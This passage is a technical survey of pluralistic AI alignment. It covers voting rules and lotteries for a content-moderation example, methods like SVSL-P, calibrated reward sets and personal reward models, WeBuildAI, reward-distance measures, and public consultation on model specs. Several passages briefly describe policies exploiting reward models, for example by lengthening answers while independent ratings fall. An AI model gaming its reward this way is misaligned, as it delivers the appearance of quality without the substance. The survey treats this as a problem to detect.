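Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise average utility while limiting how much any individual or group may lose. Suppose the moderators agree that each group must get at least 4 points on average. The best lottery then chooses A two-thirds of the time and C one-third. The table compares this with the other rules, assuming that the scores are known and that both groups' utilities are measured on the same scale.

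| Rule | Policy | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, Copeland, Nash learning or highest average | Always A | 8 | 2 | 5.6 |
| Highest average with at least 4 for each group | A 67%, C 33% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| Random dictatorship | A 60%, C 40% | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.12 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | A 50%, C 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best result for the worse-off group, no lotteries | Always B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

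Lotteries can protect the minority with a fairly small loss of average utility. Guaranteeing it 4 points lowers the average by 0.4 points, and equal treatment lowers it by 0.6. But a lottery that is fair on average doesn't help someone who receives a threat that stays up. If the network rules out lotteries for that reason, the 4-point minimum also leads to B, and the loss rises to 1.6. The moderators then have to choose between a policy that gives the minority almost nothing it wants and the policy with the lowest average of the three.

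## Learning separate objectives for different people and groups

All these losses come from applying the same policy to everyone. If the network could give the majority policy A and the minority policy C, each group would get 8 points, while no single policy averages more than 5.6. The designer would then need to learn several objectives instead of one pooled reward.

Whether people can have separate policies depends on who bears the consequences. A chatbot that gives private advice can be blunt with one user and gentle with another, but a dam releases the same water for everyone downstream. Moderation on a social network falls in between. The network can hide insults only from users who don't want to see them, but hiding a death threat from its target doesn't stop other people from reading it, so threats need one rule for everyone. Separate objectives still help there because they show whose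 wishes the rule overrides, but somebody has to choose how to combine them.

### Groups with the same values and different weights

The method of Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, called SVSL-P, learns one reward vector for a whole society, a set of weights for each group within it, and a policy for each group. People compare pairs of trajectories on each value separately and then overall. The answers about single values mainly determine the reward vector, and the overall answers determine the weights. Three measures, each between 0 and 1, describe the quality of the result:

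- *Coherence* is 1 minus the average share of pairs that a person and the shared reward function rank differently on one value.
- *Representativeness* is 1 minus the average share of pairs that a person and the person's group rank differently overall.
- *Conciseness* is the share of pairs that the two most similar groups rank differently.

Sixty percent of the moderators rank the policies A, B, C and 40% rank them C, B, A. A single group with the majority's ranking has a representativeness of 0.6. Adding a second group with the minority's ranking raises representativeness to 1, and conciseness is also 1 because the groups disagree on all three pairs of policies. Splitting the majority into one group with a weight of 0.8 on free expression and another with 0.7 leaves representativeness at 1 but lowers conciseness to 0, because both groups rank the policies A, B, C.

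With coherence as the first priority, the method tries to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

This is zero for both the two-group and the three-group solutions, so the formula doesn't penalise redundant groups when the fit is perfect. The software also merges groups whose weights all differ by less than 0.05, but groups with weights of 0.8 and 0.7 are too far apart to be merged.

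Training has four steps:

1. Fit the reward vector and the groups to a fixed set of comparisons until coherence on every value and representativeness reach 0.85.
2. Run the current policies and ask a random selection of people to compare the new trajectories.
3. Assign each person to the group that best predicts their overall answers, then update the reward vector and the weights.
4. Improve the policies and return to step 2.

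Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on two simulated societies. In the first, 15 people with five sets of weights judged how firefighters balanced professionalism (best practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the second, 28 people with 14 sets of weights judged a car on reaching its destination, respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumpy roads.

The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL learns only from the fixed comparisons and trains policies afterwards. PbMORL collects new comparisons but doesn't identify groups, so the researchers assigned each person to whichever of several evenly spaced sets of weights fitted them best. The table shows averages over ten runs. Hypervolume is calculated from the groups' policies only, as a percentage of the hypervolume a standard algorithm achieved with the true rewards.

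| Method | Representativeness | Lowest coherence | Conciseness | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firefighters** | | | | |
| SVSL | 0.915 | 0.858 | 0.163 | 0% |
| PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.863 | 0.067 | 77% |
| SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.951 | 0.049 | 96% |
| **Car** | | | | |
| SVSL | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.051 | 39% |
| PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.649 | 0.031 | 97% |
| SVSL-P | 0.908 | 0.748 | 0.044 | 95% |

SVSL-P represented people best in both tests. In the car test, it summarised the 14 sets of weights with four to six groups, but its policies were no better than PbMORL's. Evaluating a reward only on recorded comparisons can be misleading, as the first row shows. SVSL's reward vector predicted more than 90% of the firefighter society's overall preferences, yet the policies trained on it were useless because it misjudged situations outside the recorded data.

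The new comparisons in step 2 fix this, but they require more answers than real people could give. In the firefighter test, the system questioned 11 of the 15 people about 300 pairs each, every 500 steps for 200,000 steps. This averages about 88,000 pairs per person, with three questions for each pair. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that real applications need far fewer comparisons.

### When people dispute what a value means

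The method assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means. Suppose 40% of moderators think the worst harm is silencing vulnerable users by removing their posts. On harm prevention, they rank the policies A, B, C, while the other 60% rank them C, B, A. Everyone ranks them A, B, C on free expression. The best shared reward function for harm prevention follows the majority, so its coherence is only 0.6, although the average over the two values is 0.8.

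The 40% put A first on both values, so they also rank the policies A, B, C overall. With the shared reward vector, any weight on free expression above 0.6 reproduces that ranking, so representativeness can be perfect even when the explanation is wrong. The system would conclude that these moderators care little about harm, when it may be what they care about most. The mistake would matter if the network considered a policy that silenced fewer vulnerable users without changing the scores in the two columns, because the system would predict that these moderators were indifferent to the difference.

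As written, SVSL-P would never get past step 1 here, because coherence on harm prevention can't reach 0.85. This is a useful warning, but low coherence doesn't prove that people disagree. Every simulated person in the two tests used the same true reward vector, yet coherence on comfort in the car test was only 0.748. The tests therefore measure how well the method recovers a shared meaning, but not how it behaves when people don't share one.

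If people's own labels for harm prevention confirm a conflict, the simplest remedy is to split the column into "harm from posts" and "harm from removals". Both camps may then agree on the scores and differ only in weights. Where no such split works, each camp needs its own reward vector, but then a weight of 0.7 on harm prevention means different things in the two camps, so their weights can't be compared. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give this as a reason for wanting a shared meaning, and leave separate meanings for future work.

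### Reproducing the split without knowing who voted

SVSL-P needs a record of which annotator made each choice, but many datasets record only how many annotators preferred each option. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) learn a small weighted set of reward functions from these counts. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that score one answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the moderators who split 60 to 40, a function that ranks the answers A, B, C with weight 0.6 and another that ranks them C, B, A with weight 0.4 form a perfectly calibrated set. The designer then trains one policy on each function.

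A few functions are enough for a good approximation. One way to get them is to copy the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators. If a share p of all annotators prefer one answer, the average squared error in estimating that share is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k) however large the population is. With 25 functions, the typical error is at most 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated set in general, unless P equals NP.

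In practice, the method trains one reward model to match the share of annotators who prefer each answer, trains the next on what the first left unexplained, readjusts the models' weights, and repeats. On four datasets, sets of two to four models had a lower error on new prompts than any single model that always sides with one answer or the other. The gains levelled off at around six models. One of the datasets, PersonalLLM, used scores from AI models instead of human annotators.

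That baseline is easy to beat because it treats every split vote as unanimous. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict shares, and its predictions for the moderators were within a few percentage points. Learning several functions has an advantage when the designer trains policies, because a policy trained on the single score nearly always chooses A, while policies trained on the two functions keep both views available.

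A perfectly calibrated set may consist of functions that match nobody's ranking, because pooled comparisons don't determine people's first choices. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking people to rank more answers at once.

A calibrated set may also include an extreme function. Halpern and colleagues prove that a designer can remove outliers while losing only limited accuracy, but their definition of an outlier sets a high threshold when people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, the average majority is 63%, so even the best function contradicts a random annotator at least 37% of the time. A function counts as an outlier only if it does so more than twice as often, or over 74% of the time. A function that favoured death threats but was otherwise ordinary would not count as an outlier, so the designer should check each function separately on dangerous requests.

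### A personal reward model from a few answers

If users are willing to answer some questions, a system can learn objectives for each person. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use the same structure:

score for this user = w₁f₁(answer) + w₂f₂(answer) + …

The system learns the functions f₁, f₂ and so on from many people's comparisons, so it only has to find the weights for a new user. In the moderation example, two reliable answers can narrow a user's weight on free expression to between 0.5 and 0.6. Preferring A to C means the weight is above 0.5, and preferring C to B means it is below 0.6.

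Several methods learn a set of reward functions shared by all users, then combine them using weights fitted to each person. According to *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), a few dozen ranked pairs are enough to fit a new user's weights with ordinary logistic regression. *LoRe* (2025) makes each user's weights sum to 1, so their personal score is a weighted average of the shared scores. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) reduces the number of questions by choosing each one based on how uncertain the system still is. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also learns starting weights that can be fitted to a new user in one or a few small adjustments. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) instead personalises the parameters inside the reward model, by combining a shared matrix with a small one for each user.

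These methods can represent a combination of tastes that no earlier user had, but they cannot represent a concern, such as a right of appeal, if none of the shared functions measures it. Nobody labelled the training answers by value, so the functions have no names. A user may learn that function 3 has a weight of 0.4 without being able to tell what it rewards. With SVSL-P, people must answer many more questions, but they can read and dispute the result.

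### Personal models that vote

When one decision binds everyone, a system can learn a model of each person's preferences, use it to predict how that person would vote, and combine the predicted votes. Procaccia (2026), in *Social Choice and AI*, calls this "virtual democracy". *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version that used data from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should sacrifice if its brakes failed. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million comparisons, an average of 14 each.

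Noothigattu and colleagues' method estimates the weight each voter gives to features such as the number and age of the victims, then merges all the voters' models into one. When a self-driving car faces a dilemma, the merged model predicts how the population would rank the options, and a voting rule picks the winner. They would use this method only if the car had no technical means of avoiding the dilemma and the law did not settle the choice.

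They prove that, with their merged model, the option with the highest average score is a winner under all the common voting rules. The choice of rule therefore makes no difference, but only because the merging has already settled the dispute. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) explain in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that the merged model averages everyone's weights. The moderators' average weight on free expression is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.56, so A wins with 5.6 points under every rule. The merged model represents a single average moderator with some random variation, so the vote no longer includes the two opposed groups.

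Feffer and colleagues show that averaging gives a minority less than its share of the disputed decisions. They treat each group's weights as an arrow, and the angle between two arrows measures how far the groups' priorities differ. By their formula, a minority of 40% gets its way in 37% of disputed cases when the angle is 90 degrees, and in 26% at 150 degrees, where the groups want nearly opposite things. A minority of 20% gets its way in 16% of disputed cases at 90 degrees and 6% at 150 degrees. If both groups misreport their weights strategically, there may be no stable outcome, and whenever there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

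People who answered the Moral Machine's puzzles out of curiosity also did not necessarily agree to vote on what cars should do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that the project's creators originally meant to describe people's preferences, and that some of them then proposed using the data to automate decisions.

### Sharing out donated food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues asked people to build models for a decision that affected them, and kept the models separate until the vote. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Employees chose the recipient of each donation by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Distributing the donations more equally could make the drives longer.

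The 23 participants were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. Each answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation, based on factors such as travel time, poverty and the date of the last donation. A computer fitted a weighted sum of these factors to the answers. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand, and most of them then answered more questions to update the learned model.

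The researchers tested the learned models and the written rules on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average and the written rules 78%. Ten of the fifteen participants chose the learned model to represent them. One man kept his written rule, although its accuracy was 76% and the learned model's was 90%, because he thought policy should follow principles and not case-by-case choices. An employee's written rule favoured poorer areas, while her comparisons gave more weight to travel time, another sign that the form of a question can change the answer.

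For each donation, every model ranks the available recipient organisations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. All but one of the participants wanted a group's influence to depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three employees took part, each employee had about eight times as many votes as a donor. The software shows the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group ranked them. An employee then makes the final choice.

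Lee and colleagues ran the vote on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 if every organisation receives the same amount to 100 if one receives everything.

| | Employees' choices | Models' vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the less favoured half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
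| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In a simulation, the vote spread donations more equally, sent more to poorer areas and shortened the trips. The simulation included only some of the constraints that employees face, such as opening hours and the types of food an organisation accepts. Part of the improvement could disappear if organisations turned donations down. The people who eat the food did not take part, and staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them.

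Participants generally trusted the algorithm and the charity more afterwards. One volunteer trusted the charity less because she saw that its employees gave little weight to poverty and access to food. The participants all favoured need and short distances but disagreed about whether larger or smaller organisations should come first. Lee and colleagues observe that people who fully agree on a principle tend to disagree about how an algorithm should implement it. Their design partly hides such disputes because it measures need by poverty rates and similar figures, so a participant with another idea of need can only change the weights.

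*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* argues more broadly that participation based on individual preferences can hinder social justice, using the assignment of students to schools as its example. It calls for more expressive forms of participation. Similarly, the food charity's participants could rank recipients but could not use their models to ask for more drivers. Interviews and meetings could collect such proposals, while the models handle the hundred or so donations on a busy day.

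A dam operator makes fewer decisions and could open more of them to discussion. In *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, Shapira, Xiong and Singh describe work on small portfolios of policies that stay close to the best under many rules for combining people's interests. The people affected could then compare a few plans without first agreeing on a definition of fairness.

### Echo chambers, limits and privacy

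A policy trained to please one person may keep repeating that person's opinions. Halpern and colleagues keep their sets of reward functions small partly to avoid this, since each policy then serves many people. They suggest three ways to use the policies: show every policy's answer or merge the answers into one, let users pick a policy, or choose one at random for each request. Someone who always picks the same policy may still hear only one side. Random choice preserves variety across the population but could give the same person contradictory advice from one day to the next. Showing several answers seems best for a political question, though it would be tedious for someone who wants help with a cover letter.

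Designers can also restrict what users may personalise. They can let a user's weights change the tone of an answer or the order of its considerations, but not its facts. They could also set a minimum score on harm prevention that applies whatever the user's weights. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participants' influence with principles that everyone could accept, but leave open how to draw that boundary. On highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues often prefer a neutral answer or a refusal over an answer that mirrors the population's views, but they warn that neutral wording can hide its own bias.

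Personal models also threaten privacy. Someone's weights on free expression and harm prevention are close to a political profile, and a few dozen answers may be enough to compute them. Pairwise calibration avoids creating such profiles because it needs only counts. But a designer who discards identities can no longer detect random answers by asking the same person twice, or find a person's first choice by linking their comparisons. A compromise is to learn the shared functions from paid volunteers who agree to have their answers linked, and to store each user's weights only on that user's device. The company would then find it harder to check whether people with unusual values get worse advice, unless some of them agree to share their weights for a test.

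## Testing the learned objectives and reopening them

The moderators never agreed on the right policy, so nobody has a set of correct answers to test the whole system against. A team can still check whether the system predicts each group's judgements, how far the result depends on the team's assumptions, what the trained policy does in unfamiliar cases, and whether outsiders find it acceptable. It makes sense to check these in that order, because the early checks take little work and a failure there makes the later ones pointless.

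### Predicting new judgements

The usual test is to set some comparisons aside before training and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. The overall accuracy can hide a serious failure for a small group. In the MaxMin-RLHF simulations, for example, the reward model that did worse than guessing for the minority still predicted 69% of all choices correctly, because the majority was ten times larger. A team should therefore report each group's accuracy separately.

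The target accuracy is below 100% because moderators are inconsistent and disagree with each other. If moderators repeat 80% of their answers when they see the same pair twice, even a perfect model of them would predict only about 89% of their answers. On pairs that divide the moderators 60 to 40, no single reward function can predict more than 60% of the answers.

It also helps to test learned objectives on new people as well as new comparisons, as Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) did in *CoVal*. About 1,000 people had written and rated criteria for good answers to value-laden questions. The researchers generated new answers to 140 of the questions and asked 982 people, including 297 newcomers, to rank them. Both newcomers and returning participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. The scores matched the crowd's averaged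 ranking on about 75% of pairs, so they predicted the crowd's overall preferences better than those of individuals.

The researchers also tested short lists of at most four popular and compatible criteria per question. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, some people had wanted no religious commentary and others had wanted Islamic context, and the short list left out both requests. Short lists matched the crowd's ranking on 76% of pairs, slightly more than the full lists, so a team that looked only at this average would not notice that it had discarded the disputed criteria.

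### Changing the assumptions

The next check is to refit the reward with other features, other values of β and other samples of people, and see whether the decision changes. In the earlier example, the expert picks A over C three times in four, and the new policy scores 6 on free expression and 9 on harm prevention. The new policy beats A if the expert's weight on free expression is below 0.69, which is the case for any β above 0.29. The designer therefore needs only evidence about whether β is above or below 0.29. Comparisons between A and B can provide it, since this expert would pick A more than 70% of the time if β is above 0.29, and less often if it is below.

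When the reward function is a neural network, there may be no weights to compare. Comparing the rewards themselves is misleading, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*. Multiplying every reward by 100 changes the rewards a lot but not the ranking of policies. Two functions with tiny rewards can give nearly equal values but rank all policies in opposite orders.

*EPIC*, a measure introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), corrects for this without training a policy. It first removes potential shaping, whose bonuses cancel out. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a chosen mix of situations and actions. The distance is

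√[(1 − ρ) / 2],

which is 0 for equivalent functions, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

*STARC* also removes redistribution, the other change that leaves the ranking of policies intact. One version has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with the action's average advantage over a fixed policy, such as acting at random.
2. Divide each function's advantages by their overall size, so that scale no longer matters.
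3. Measure the distance between the two sets of numbers. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) halves it, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.

We can apply this to the moderators by treating the choice of policy as a single decision. The majority's utilities for A, B and C are 8, 4 and 2, so their advantages over a random choice are 3.33, −0.67 and −2.67. The minority's advantages are −2.67, −0.67 and 3.33. The distance between the groups is 0.98, close to the maximum. If a second sample of the majority gave a weight of 0.7 on free expression instead of 0.8, the distance between the two estimates would be only 0.05. The distance between the groups is therefore much larger than the uncertainty about the majority's weights.

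Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, choosing it loses at most

constant × (range of true returns) × distance,

as measured by the true reward. They also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some choice would be costly. In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. When people disagree, there is no single true reward to put into this formula, but a team can compute the distance from each group's own function.

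The STARC distance between two reward functions depends on the environment. The function that deducts 1 point for every removal and the one that deducts 10 for every overturned removal have a distance of zero while 10% of removals are overturned. If removing a threat earns 6 points and removing an insult earns 3 before these deductions, and a new appeals board overturns 50% of removals, the distance rises to 0.68, almost as if the functions were unrelated. A team should therefore compute STARC for the conditions in which the system will work. EPIC does not account for how actions lead to results, so it can report a difference between these functions even when they rank all policies identically.

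Both measures are harder to use in large problems. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact EPIC needs every possible step from one situation to another, which is feasible only in small environments. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC scores learned rewards on situations unlike their training data, where their values are inaccurate. STARC can work from samples, but noise inflates it. In a simulated robot task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent functions, and 1.71 between opposite ones. (They did not halve the distances.)

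### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Suppose a reward model ranks 1,000 possible answers correctly, except that it gives the worst one the highest score. It orders 99.8% of all pairs correctly, but a policy that maximises its score always gives the worst answer. The damage depends on how strongly the system optimises the score. A system that uses *best-of-N sampling*, drawing 16 of the answers at random and keeping the one with the highest score, picks the worst answer only 1.6% of the time.

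Real models show a similar contrast between sampling and training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a test in which a reward model must usually pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, test scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of answers from best-of-16 sampling. When the researchers used 17 reward models for full reinforcement learning, the scores roughly identified the weak ones, but models scoring anywhere from 50 to 68 produced about equally good policies. Some of the highest scorers produced poor policies, and these reward models had either a different base model from the policy or different training prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using a good one's recipe, instead of using the top scorer as it is.

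*R-Align* (2026) compared two reward models with similar scores on standard tests. The reward rose steadily during training with both. The policy trained with one kept improving, but the other policy's results collapsed on general tasks, science, coding and following instructions. A team therefore can't rely on those test scores or on the reward curve. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores by making answers longer, whereas training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

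These results provide little evidence about contested objectives, because Malik and colleagues mostly chose questions with checkable answers and were deliberately cautious with safety questions on which users may disagree. But one part of their test could be adapted for such objectives. It uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks that the gap in score between right and wrong answers is larger than any gap among the right ones. A moderation team could check that its reward model scores A and C, which both have defenders, closer to each other than either is to a policy that everyone rejects.

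*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests how well reward models follow individual preferences. It reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with the quality of the resulting answers than those of other tests, both for best-of-N sampling and for full training. This is encouraging for personal assistants, but a high correlation across users could still hide a group that the system serves badly. The MaxMin-RLHF simulations are weak evidence that accuracy within a group matters. In them, one reward model predicted the minority's choices badly, and the policy trained with it served the minority worse than the starting model did.

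### New situations and new reviewers

A team should therefore also test the policy itself, including on cases that the training data lacked, such as new slang, a language with few moderators, or an election. Members of each group can then judge the policy's decisions. In the firefighter simulation, such tests would have exposed the reward vector that predicted preferences well but trained useless policies.

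Reviewers who supplied no data should see the decisions and their consequences before they see any scores. They can say whether anything is unacceptable and what the team forgot to measure. For the network, the reviewers should include users as well as moderators. They needn't prefer the chosen policy. A reviewer who would have chosen C can still confirm that the system described that position fairly and that the team followed the rule it had announced.

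If reviewers find nothing unacceptable in 300 randomly chosen decisions, the true rate of unacceptable decisions could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 a day on a network that makes a million decisions daily. Rare but serious cases, such as death threats, need a separate sample.

### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely causes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| All the weight falls on one objective | The feature hardly responds to what people do, or another feature already explains the same behaviour | Change the features and ask the people concerned whether they would really ignore the rest |
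| The fitted β is near zero | People answered carelessly, follow a rule that isn't a weighted sum, or belong to groups with opposite aims | Repeat some questions and fit each person or group separately |
| Scores rise with answer length | Raters favour length, or the policy exploits a reward model that does | Compare answers of similar length and have people read the longest |
| The reward rises while independent ratings fall | Over-optimisation | Return to an earlier version and collect comparisons on the newest answers |
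| Average accuracy is good but one group's is poor | The team pooled people who want different things | Learn a separate objective for that group |
| A small change in β or the features changes the chosen policy | The data don't determine the trade-off | Report a range and look for a comparison that would narrow it |
| Annotators almost never disagree | The guidelines settled the dispute in advance, the team recruited similar people, or somebody replaced the votes with majority labels | Look at the original votes and recruit more widely |

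### Revising the objectives after deployment

Preferences can change after training, and so can the circumstances behind them, as the shifts in the Lake Como weights suggest. To detect such changes, a team can ask people the same set of questions every few months. It should include some of the same people, to see whether they have changed their minds, and some new ones, to see whether the population has changed. Small samples make real changes hard to distinguish from chance. If support for A over C falls from 70% to 60% between two samples of 100 people, chance could easily explain the drop, but with 400 people in each sample, chance probably doesn't explain it.

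The work required depends on what changed. If only the weights changed, the network can switch to another policy it has already computed. A new meaning of "harm" requires new labels and a new reward function for that column. A new objective requires scoring all the old policies again, including those the team had rejected, because some may now join the Pareto front, as policy D does once a column for appeals is added.

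Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose to automate the simplest kind of revision. Like Harland's earlier agent that apologises, the system switches between finished policies according to the user's reactions, such as facial expressions or tone of voice. One suggested formula for updating each objective's weight is

change = a × reaction × (observed score − ideal score) − t,

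where a sets the step size and t is a threshold. Suppose a user reacts badly (−1) to a policy that scores 0 on harm prevention, and the user's ideal is 6. If a is 0.05 and t is 0.1, the weight on harm prevention rises by 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2.

As written, the formula wrongly changes the weights even when the user shows no reaction. A neutral reaction of 0 lowers every weight by 0.1, so 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.6 and 0.2. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.75 and 0.25, which moves the system further towards free expression. A better threshold would ignore small changes.

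The proposal is a framework without experiments. It assumes that the system can tell what a frown is about and that one of the finished policies suits the user. Harland and colleagues acknowledge that correction comes only after the system has behaved badly, so users may be owed an explanation and a remedy. The personal reward models of 2025 and 2026 address a similar problem with explicit answers, which are easier to interpret than a frown. A sensible combination would respond to a bad reaction by asking the user a question rather than switching policies at once. For decisions that bind everyone, people should review the policy after many bad reactions, since an organised group could otherwise change it by complaining.

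### How OpenAI consulted the public

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to revise the company's written rules using public input. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could write in their own language. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, rated some criteria and could add their own.

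OpenAI then had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, people agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% may overstate support for the Spec, because the model had already been trained on data about human preferences.

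OpenAI turned the gaps into proposals in two ways. In one, a language model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked those changes against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as how people wanted a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. Staff then reviewed the proposals, and the company adopted some, postponed some and rejected others.

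According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, one adopted change clarified the rule on political persuasion. The new wording, in the edition of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October, allows political content for a broad audience whatever the topic, politician or party, provided it doesn't exploit the characteristics of a particular group. OwnYourAI also lists two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt at the time. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI considered too risky because of large-scale targeting. Many also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards. The October edition still restricted both.

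The process gave outsiders some influence, but over a narrow range. It compared the public's views with the company's and used only preferences that participants largely shared. OpenAI left disagreements among the participants for later research, so the process didn't address disputes like the moderators'. Participants judged each answer without weighing wider effects, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals matched their views. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and has since released the participants' criteria in *CoVal*, including those that conflict, so other researchers can study the disagreements.

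Changing the written rules also doesn't ensure that a model will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models against their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's rules 79% of the time on average, and less often on some important ones, including the rule against political manipulation. In the main test, a model from the same company judged the answers, so an independent judge might produce different figures.

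### A record that others can use

People can't challenge a decision if they don't know how the team made it. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) noted that OpenAI publishes a version history of its Spec. It found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. For the moderation system, a useful record could fit on one page:

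| Question | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Whose data did the team use? | Comparisons from 100 moderators, of whom 60 put more weight on free expression and 40 on harm prevention. Forty users whose posts the network had removed reviewed the results but supplied no data. |
| Which objectives did it leave out? | The right of appeal, because the logs don't record appeals, and the effect on people who had already left the network, because the team couldn't reach them. |
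| What did it assume? | Everyone's points are worth the same. Repeated questions supported the chosen β. |
| Which rule settled the conflict? | The highest average utility that gives each group at least 4 points, without lotteries. This selected B. Without the minimum, A would have won. |
| Who can reopen the decision? | Any 10 moderators or 500 users. A review also starts automatically if the system predicts less than 75% of either group's repeatable judgements, or if the law changes. |

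The last entry also needs a deadline and a named body that must reply in public. At least some of the body's members should come from outside the team that built the system, because that team would otherwise be judging complaints about its own work.
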